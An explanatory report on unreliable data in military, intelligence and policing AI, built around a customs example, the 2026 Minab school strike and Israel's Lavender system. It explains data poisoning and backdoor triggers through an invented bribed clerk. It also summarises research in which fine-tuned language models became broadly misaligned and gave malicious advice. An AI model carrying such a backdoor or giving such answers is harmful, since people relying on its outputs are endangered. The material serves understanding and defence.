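# Unreliable Training Data in Sensitive AI Systems: Risks to Public Safety and National Security

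## How data makes an AI system unreliable

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function whose settings come from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such systems to help select targets, intelligence services to write reports, police forces to direct patrols, and doctors and patients to answer medical questions. Within five months of its launch, over 1.3 million US defence personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). In all these uses, the output depends on data collected earlier, often for another purpose, which may be wrong, out of date, badly labelled or deliberately corrupted.

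Training data is the examples from which a model learns its behaviour. Operating data is what the finished system receives when people use it, such as records, documents and sensor readings. In early 2026, commercial models on the US military's classified networks could read secret material to answer a question without learning from it, and The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to train models on such material. That change matters for reliability because an error in operating data affects the answers that draw on that item, whereas an error in training data becomes part of the model's behaviour, where nobody can simply look it up and correct it. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) described a "pixel to torque" problem: when a self-driving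 car acts wrongly, it is hard to know whether the camera image, the training data or the model's internals caused it.

### One record, from camera to checkpoint

Suppose a customs service wants a system that tells guards which vans to search. A baker's van has the plate 8K-417, and a smuggler's has the plate BK-417.

Errors can first enter when data is collected. For example, a roadside camera photographs a smuggler's van outside a warehouse at two in the morning, and the camera's software misreads a B on the license plate as an 8. The misread number matches a baker's plate, so the baker's file now contains a night trip he never made.

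An analyst then gives the file a label, which is the answer attached to a training example, here "smuggling" or "not smuggling". A label is only somebody's attempt to state the ground truth, meaning what is really the case. The analyst sees the night trip and picks "smuggling". Even experts with much better evidence struggle to label data. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease agreed with one another 55.4% of the time, and with their own earlier grades 70.7% of the time.

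In training, the developers run the model over 100,000 labelled files, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's settings to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The baker's file shifts the settings very slightly towards treating bakery vans as suspect. One file in 100,000 hardly matters, but if the software misreads every B, hundreds of files shift the settings in the same direction, which matters much more. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies warn that inaccurate material can also compromise any further models that developers build on the first one.

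Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A border district fine-tunes the customs model on 500 local files, including the baker's, which raises his share of the data from one in 100,000 to one in 500.

Errors at this stage can spread to unrelated subjects, at least in large language models, the models behind chatbots, which learn to write from large amounts of text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly with ideas such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly worse effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with training material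 that looks harmless. As they made the training answers to maths problems more wrong, the share of misaligned answers, such as malicious ones, to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Training sets that taught a single false news item could also cause misaligned answers, and a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of those sets.

Both teams' main experiments used datasets that were wrong throughout, which rarely happens by accident, so they do not show that a single error, such as a misread number plate, would turn a model malicious. With ordinary human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw the broad effect only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Training on 200 sound examples removed the effect from a model that had learned to write insecure code.

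The share of bad examples a model can tolerate is less clear. According to *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), models fell far below the original GPT-4o in both performance and safety once 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), by contrast, a much smaller model learned mathematics from a set in which 25% of the worked solutions were complete nonsense, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of that achieved with human-written solutions. That experiment measured accuracy in mathematics and not safety, so both results may well be right, but neither gives a customs service a number it could rely on.

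The last stage is use. When the baker drives up to the checkpoint, the system retrieves his file as operating data, and the false night trip raises his score above the threshold for a search. He is now a false positive, a person or thing that a system has wrongly flagged. The guards may keep treating him as a smuggler even after they smell the bread because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. One bad record is enough to cause a false positive at this stage, even if the model is working perfectly.

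Stale or missing data can cause harm by keeping a case from human review. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a transaction that would score 0.85 for fraud risk on correct data but scores 0.62 on stale data, below the threshold for review.

The search then adds a new entry to the baker's file, "stopped on suspicion", which can be used in the next round of training. The NSA says operators need to verify and validate a model again each time new data or user feedback goes into it. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, add another feedback loop because they store notes and read them back later. One data architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent whose stored notes had become corrupted. The agent responded strangely until staff cleared its memory and reloaded the code.

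In the baker's case, the harm appeared at the checkpoint, but the problem needed to be fixed at the camera. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the normal pattern, in which the control belongs in a different layer of the system from the one where the harm appears.

### Five faults

A misread plate is only one way for such a system to go wrong. Its data could have any of these faults:

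- Wrong records: the software reads a B as an 8, and the smuggler's trip enters the baker's file.
- Loose labels: analysts mark every van that ever stopped near the warehouse as "smuggling", whatever it carried.
- Unrepresentative samples: all the cameras stand on the southern road, so the training data contains almost no vans from the north.
- Outdated data: the file still lists the warehouse as a smugglers' depot two years after a school moved in.
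- Deliberate poisoning: a smuggler bribes a clerk to add 200 invented reports of clean searches, all of vans with green tarpaulins.

Outdated data can mean a single stale record, like the entry for the warehouse. It can also mean that the whole model is out of date, because its examples show only vans and the smugglers have switched to motorcycles. Data drift is a growing mismatch between the data a model learned from and the world in which people use it.

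Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns. In the bribed clerk's case, it would create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a certain signal, the trigger, is present. The model would work normally on every van except those with a green tarpaulin, which it would wave through. An invented search report can look exactly like an honest one, but its provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has changed it, often exposes it.

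### Random errors and systematic ones

Two datasets with the same number of errors can produce very different models, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random errors as those that occur unpredictably and push the labels in no particular direction, and systematic errors as those that depart from the truth in a consistent way.

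Guan and colleagues showed how much random labeling error a model can tolerate. They randomly changed labels in a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose true labels are known, and then trained a small network on it. The network misread 1.01% of the test digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

A network can learn from mostly wrong labels if the correct label is still the most common one for each digit. When 80% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 20% of the images of a 3 are still labelled "3", while each of the nine wrong digits appears on only about 8.9%. Over thousands of images, the network therefore learns to answer "3". If 90% of labels were wrong, all ten digits would be equally common and the network could learn nothing from the labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*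 (2017) reports that networks also coped with errors that favoured some wrong labels over others, as long as the correct label remained the most likely by at least a small margin.

That margin is much smaller when there are only two labels, such as "smuggling" and "not smuggling", because random errors in half the files make the labels no better than a coin toss. Errors do even more harm when smuggling is rare. If 100 of the 100,000 vans belong to smugglers and 2% of all labels flip at random, 98 smugglers' vans and 1,998 other vans will be labeled "smuggling", so about 95% of those labels will be false. A model could in principle still find the pattern, since 98% of smugglers' vans have the label and only 2% of the others do, but it would have only 98 correctly labeled examples of smuggling to learn from.

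Adding more data does not cancel out systematic errors. If plate-reading software turns every B into an 8, more footage adds more false trips for people whose plates start with 8, and nothing in the data shows that the trips come from a defect in the camera rather than from those drivers. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) measures how often a model's errors match errors in its training labels. The researchers had a large language model label the names in a set of texts, then trained another model on those labels. Of the names that the trained model missed, 79% were in places where the labelling model had also gone wrong. The figure was 55% for names that it put in the wrong category, so a fair number of those mistakes did not come from the labels.

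The digit experiment therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who works with police or intelligence files. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) makes the general point that networks easily handle evenly spread errors, and that testing with only such errors can lead to misleading conclusions.

### Why sensitive data is harder to check

In public safety, highly sensitive data means information, such as intelligence, police and health records, in which an error can injure people or mislead a state. The official American term, *sensitive information*, is narrower. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as information whose loss, misuse, or unauthorised disclosure or modification could harm the national interest or people's privacy, and excludes classified information.

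Few people are allowed to look at such data. Under the Pentagon plan that The Decoder described, AI company staff would see classified training data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The engineers who know the model's weaknesses and the analysts who know the material may therefore never review the same file together. Deborah Frincke, then the NSA's research director, told an AI conference that without people who can "help you get to ground truth," a system may give a mechanical answer rather than an accurate one, according to Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*. Her agency let analysts mark each output with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which is sensible but depends on the analyst knowing the right answer.

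Cross-checking needs a second source, but agencies deliberately keep sensitive systems separate. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, notes that the US military runs commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems, and that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces. In the invented country, the vehicle registry records that 8K-417 belongs to a baker, but the customs analysts may have no right to query it. Organisational gaps have a similar effect even without secrecy. Gopinath and colleagues found that teams owned individual sources, models or checks but no role was responsible for the chain between them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

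The true outcome of a decision often becomes known late or never. If guards search only the vans that the system flags, nobody finds out what the others carried. In medicine, experts can sometimes settle the correct answer afterwards. Guan and colleagues had three retinal specialists discuss every disagreement about their test images until they reached a consensus. Experts cannot work out later what an unsearched van was carrying. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* points out that even when someone discovers that a data source was faulty, identifying the past decisions it affected requires both the true outcomes and independent evidence of where the data came from.

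Some teams use the model to check its own training data. An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues ran a trained model over all the data and sent back for rework any sequence where the model's output differed strongly from the label. This finds mistakes on a scale that human reviewers could not match. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so the check misses any defect those labels never captured, and that defect goes back into training.

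Restricted access does have one advantage for reliability, which is that fewer outsiders get the chance to tamper.

### Integrity, confidentiality and a model's own errors

Much of the work on AI and secret data concerns leaks. Fortune (2026) described US agencies and their suppliers trying to use language models on confidential data without exposing the wrong information. Leaks are failures of confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who should not see it. Integrity means that the information can be trusted, and data can need one without the other. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) rates the two separately by the harm a failure would do. In its examples, extremely sensitive police investigations rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity. Sensor readings from a system that distributes power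 to a large military installation rate "not applicable" for confidentiality and high for integrity, because a leak would hurt nobody but false readings could have severe effects.

NIST counts only unauthorised modification or destruction as a loss of integrity. The baker's file passes that test because nobody altered it after the camera wrote it. A checksum, a short code that changes whenever the data changes, would confirm this. The US intelligence agencies' definition, which the NSA quotes, is wider and covers how far data can be trusted given its provenance and its conformity with the rules for such data. But even a complete provenance record would only lead an investigator back to the camera, and somebody would still have to compare the photograph with the text.

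The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *What Should We Know About AI Risks?* lists data leaks and faulty training as separate risks with separate remedies, but the remedies can conflict. To guard against leaks, the service advises removing classified information from any training data. A model for intelligence work would then have to learn from the remaining data, which may poorly represent the material its users work with.

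Language models can give wrong answers even when their training data contain no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the standard first stage of training would produce models that make errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this stage. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers rarely end up with more cautious models because most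 tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, which makes guessing the better strategy.

An investigator can often tell whether an error came from the operating data or from the model itself by retrieving the data and checking it against the ground truth, if that is available. Faults in training data cannot be traced this way. An engineer who works on self-driving cars told Gopinath and colleagues that the model leaves no trace of its reasoning, so engineers have to diagnose errors by running experiments and comparing versions.

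## The Minab school strike and outdated target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US military files still listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, although it had been a school for years.

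The fault lay in operating data. Officials who have described the strike blame an outdated record and the people who failed to correct it, not anything a model learned in training. The case differs from that of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose problems began with loosely labelled training data. Correcting the building's entry would probably have kept the school off the target list, and better training data would not have made that correction.

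Almost everything known about the internal process comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies on people directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, with background from more than two dozen others. Intelligence agencies, commanders and software suppliers all have reasons to want someone else blamed, so details from only one side deserve caution. Events on the ground are better documented. Commercial satellite images show how the site changed, and The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school.

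### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 dead. Outlets abroad reported Iranian state media's figure of 168 in two ways. Some gave it as the total, while Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 dead. The higher figure probably explains why some later articles refer to nearly 200 dead.

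On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war. Early counts were unreliable because about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. The revised toll consisted of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old foetus.

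Airwars looks for an independent source for each name rather than relying on a government's list alone. By October 2026 it had named at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Many of its sources are Iranian news outlets, so the count is not wholly independent of the Iranian state, but a list of names, ages and family ties is much harder to invent than a total. Human Rights Watch (2026) also matched some names from early lists to the identifying information on body bags and caskets. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist doubted the early figures and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. Airwars reports that the school had boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above.

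### A record that nobody corrected

The school building was once part of the base. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, and that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In its own study of the images, The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, and that the building had three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls that were now blue and pink. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. It is not clear exactly when the school opened.

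The US record did not change. According to a former senior defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, specialised analysts mark a building as a target years in advance, under several layers of oversight, but may not look at it again until commanders consider a strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number and that military agencies and commands are responsible for maintaining the intelligence behind it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the database, had long paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy.

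In 2019 an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and wrote a remark about it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, the analyst entered the remark in a digital tool not linked to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator who wrote to the defence secretary about the strike, complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

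Those later reviews may have made matters worse, because a record that several people have confirmed looks more trustworthy, even if each reviewer only repeated the first analyst's judgement.

Targeting officials were reportedly using images that nobody had updated for seven years. Such images would date from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play markings were already there. If the figure is right, the images were recent enough to reveal a school, and the failure was that nobody compared them properly with the classification. Former military officials gave the news site Semafor a similar explanation. According to Newser's summary, they said analysts missed subtle but important changes in the satellite images, and either overlooked the school or never entered it in US databases. The 2019 analyst evidently did notice something, but different people looked at the site over the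 years, so both accounts can be true.

More recent evidence was also available. The school operated openly, and a satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in its yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

### MIDB, MARS and the optional check

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still describes MIDB as the authoritative source of target intelligence worldwide. MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. It therefore listed the building as a target when it should have listed it as a protected site.

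In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), should automate more of the work, but the changeover is years behind schedule. The two systems now run side by side, and authoritative targeting data still relies on MIDB.

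At least two of the systems in which analysts note what they see in images have historically not been connected to the official database. The loss of the 2019 remark was therefore a predictable result of this separation, and other remarks may well have been lost in the same way. When asked about MIDB's deficiencies, the delays to MARS and the mislabelled school, the DIA did not answer directly. It said that its analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with the commands.

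The Pentagon had known for years how old some of its target data was. In the mid-2010s, records for low-priority places such as Syria were found to be 10 or 20 years old, and some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

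A finished MARS might not have saved the school. According to Harici, both databases indicated that information needed updating before use. Software can easily calculate an entry's age, but it cannot detect that a school has moved in unless it has a newer source for comparison.

US doctrine provides for one further check, called target vetting, in which officials test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target list, look at new images and review any disagreement about what a target is. The step is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that runs operations against Iran, did vet targets before the war. If the Minab site was among them, the reviewers either never saw the newer evidence or saw it and did not change the classification.

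### The first-day target list

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval arm was high on Centcom's list because it defends, and sometimes disrupts, the Strait of Hormuz. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school building a military target and that Centcom officers created the strike coordinates from the DIA's data.

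Staff entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven, a software platform made by the American data company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture. Officers use it for tasks ranging from choosing targets to directing operations. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the Minab site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

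A target on such a list still has to pass through the later stages of what the military calls the kill chain, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Nobody took the school off the list. According to Newswav, at least six precise strikes landed inside the naval compound and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly. This fits an accurate attack in which the school had been wrongly chosen as a target.

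According to Cohen in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders went ahead despite database alerts that some of the information on possible Iranian targets was years old. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The alerts were automatic messages in the system used for developing targets, where a senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account.

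Analysts had tried to update the records before the attack but ran out of time. Aydogan (2026), in a summary of CNN's report for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, writes that they began with mobile targets and those that posed a greater threat, and left fixed sites for later. Some of the remaining data, including the record for the base beside the school, was more than 10 years old. This order makes sense if the main worry is that targets may have moved. The building in Minab was still at its recorded location, but its use had changed.

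A warning based on age flags every old record, accurate or not, and much of the opening target list was old. An officer who heeded every warning would have had to postpone or recheck many targets, nearly all of which may have been genuine. That makes the decision to approve the list easier to understand, but it also means that the officers who approved it knew, or could have known, that they were relying on unverified data.

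### Weighing the causes

The outdated record is the only cause that made the school a target. The other causes that officials name are reasons nobody caught the error in time.

Speed is the most obvious of these. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If, hypothetically, one target record in 200 were badly wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would contain five such records. Reviewers with enough time might catch four of them and hurried reviewers perhaps one, so wrong strikes would rise from one to four with the same data. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow.

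But haste in February 2026 cannot explain why the record had already been wrong for about nine years. Reviewers had looked at the building several times in peacetime, without that pressure.

The cuts to civilian-harm staff are harder to assess. Michigan Public (2026) reports that these teams work with commanders on target planning and make sure that targets are military sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine without ever being mandatory. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was partly a result of the cuts and partly a decision to leave the group out of planning.

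It is unclear whether the school would have been saved without the cuts. They plausibly mattered, because the teams map civilian life around a target and would have been looking for the signs of it that commercial satellite images showed. But other reviewers had missed or ignored the same signs, and a ten-person team could hardly have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days.

The fourth cause is reliance on Maven. Some Centcom staff expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to the officials involved in the investigation. It is not clear why they expected this. This is a slightly unusual form of automation bias, because the staff apparently relied on Maven for a check that nobody had assigned to it. They could then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. If CNN's account is also right, some users were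 waiting for Maven to produce warnings that were already in the databases.

Even without AI, people can make the same assumption about other people. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the US military bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

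AI can make such an error spread faster. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up that type of error. The hours that staff once spent on a target list were not a formal safety check, but somebody might have used that time to look at the picture of a football pitch.

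If CNN's sources are right, the warnings about outdated records were probably the most important safeguard that failed in the final weeks, because they concerned this exact defect and reached people with the power to act on it. The case for blaming reliance on Maven is weaker, because it rests on what some unnamed staff believed, and it is not public whether any of them handled the Minab record.

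### Palantir's reply and its later checks

A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

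Palantir's position seems sound as a description of the contract, but it leaves open whether the company should have noticed that users misunderstood its product. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, and some of its staff work inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. The company therefore had a good opportunity to learn what officers expected of the software, although no public evidence shows that it did.

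After the strike, Palantir added the kind of check that some users thought they already had. According to a person familiar with the matter, Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the check had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had caught or how many errors it misses.

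The value of such a check depends on which sources it uses. If Maven had compared the Minab entry only with other fields in MIDB, it might have flagged the entry's age but not the school. To detect the school, it would have needed the analyst's remark from 2019, a recent satellite image or an ordinary public map. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public sites such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. The Pentagon announced a similar effort, using AI agents, in the summer of 2026. A school with painted walls is a fairly easy case for this method, but a clinic that moved into a former barracks a month earlier might not be on any map yet.

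### The language model inside Maven

Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Its role there is less certain. The Arms Control Association writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

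Both descriptions could be accurate if the model searches and ranks existing records without adding new ones. Even then, the model would be influential, because its ranking helps determine which old records end up on the first day's list.

Claude may not have been the only language model used in the campaign. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration acknowledged, in a court case about one of Elon Musk's data centres, that it had used Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran.

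No public evidence shows whether any language model retrieved, summarised or ranked the Minab record. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to ordinary human error in wartime. The later account of heavy reliance on Maven does not contradict them, since software can work as designed and still pass on a false record.

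The wrong classification predates Claude's arrival in Maven by years. If a model received only an entry describing the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, nothing in its input would have shown that the entry was wrong. Only the Pentagon's investigation could establish whether the model also received the entry's age or the warnings attached to it.

### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and AP (2026) reports that the military had evidence of this almost immediately. Within a week, the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it.

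The damage assessment would normally have moved to a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. Centcom also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, according to the same sources, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the findings to avoid similar mistakes. If other records had the same defect, the people best placed to find them may not have known what to look for.

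The investigating general submitted a report to Centcom in April. A US official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. In a letter of 24 July, Kaine asked how analysts can formally report a concern about a target, what happens after they do, and why the school stayed on the list for years after the first warning. He set a deadline of 14 August. President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, told Fox News in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

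In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report. Under the law they applied, the duty to verify a target falls on the attacker, whatever a database contains or a supplier's contract promises.

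As of 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, O'Connor reports.

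## Lavender and loosely labelled training data

Lavender is an Israeli military system that reportedly gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the army relied heavily on the system in the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. According to the investigation, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army says Lavender is a database that helps intelligence analysts, and that an entry in it does not make anyone a target.

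Unlike Maven, which passed on existing target records, Lavender looked for new suspects who resembled known ones, so its results depended on whom the army had labelled a militant in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that "they used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely" and included civil defence workers, who do rescue work and fight fires. He said the team also trained the system on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

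That account of the labels comes from one anonymous person. The investigation is based on testimony from six intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000.

### Learning from known members only

Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabeled learning. Its main evidence is a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. According to Abraham, the talk's slides show the tool learning the characteristics of known Hamas operatives from data about them, then rating other Palestinians by their similarity to them. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender itself, so its claim about the method is a well-supported guess.

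A spam filter normally learns from two sets of emails, one marked as spam and one marked as harmless. Positive-unlabelled learning uses one marked set and one unmarked set. The army would have a short list of confirmed members (the positives) and a very large population about whom it knows nothing for certain (the unlabelled).

In the simplest version, the developers treat everyone without a label as a non-member, although they know that some are members, and train a model to tell the labelled people from the rest. Undiscovered members often resemble the labelled ones, so they still get high scores. The developers can turn the score into a probability of membership if they know what share of all members have labels. Suppose one member in ten has a label. If 5% of the people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts have labels, then about 50% of the people with that pattern are members.

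This calculation works only if the labelled members are typical of all members, which is doubtful in Gaza. B., a senior officer, told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. The labelled members were therefore probably disproportionately commanders and other conspicuous people, while most of those the system was supposed to find were junior.

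The method also leaves the developers without any confirmed non-members, so they cannot calculate from the training data alone how often the model flags an innocent person. To find out, they have to investigate some of the flagged people by other means.

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, gives some of the characteristics that may raise a score. It describes a "target machine" very similar to Lavender, but doesn't name Lavender. Its examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Human Rights Watch objects that such a system can mark people as suspicious for behaviour that is neither illegal nor threatening. Data drift is another problem. After Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave in October 2023, a change of address was at best weak evidence of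 militancy. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used these characteristics, or whether anybody adjusted it after the war changed people's habits.

### How a loose label spreads

In an invented training set, 1,000 people are labelled "operative", of whom 800 are fighters and 200 are civil defence workers. The data records whether each person makes a burst of phone calls just after an air strike. Among fighters, 2% show this pattern, the same rate as in the general population, so a model trained on correct labels would learn to ignore it. But 90% of the civil defence workers show it, because they are being called out. The labelled group therefore includes 16 fighters and 180 civil defence workers with the pattern, or 19.6% of the group, nearly ten times the rate in the general population.

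The model cannot detect that the pattern comes from rescue work, so it raises the score of everyone who makes such calls, which could include ambulance drivers, nurses and perhaps electricians. Most of these people were never in the training data. Removing the 200 rescue workers from the final list of suspects would not repair the model, because it would still flag other people with similar call patterns.

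Abraham's source made the same argument about the real system. He said that even someone who thought ministry employees deserved to die should worry that training on their communications made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians when the army applied it to the whole population. If he is right, the errors in the labels were systematic rather than random.

Even careful labelling would have left some doubt about who counts as a Hamas operative. Another source asked whether the term covers someone who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things", or someone who left years ago. Human Rights Watch says that Israeli authorities use broad definitions of terrorism, and that the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". If similar definitions were used in training Lavender, its scores would reflect them, but Human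 Rights Watch does not know whether they were.

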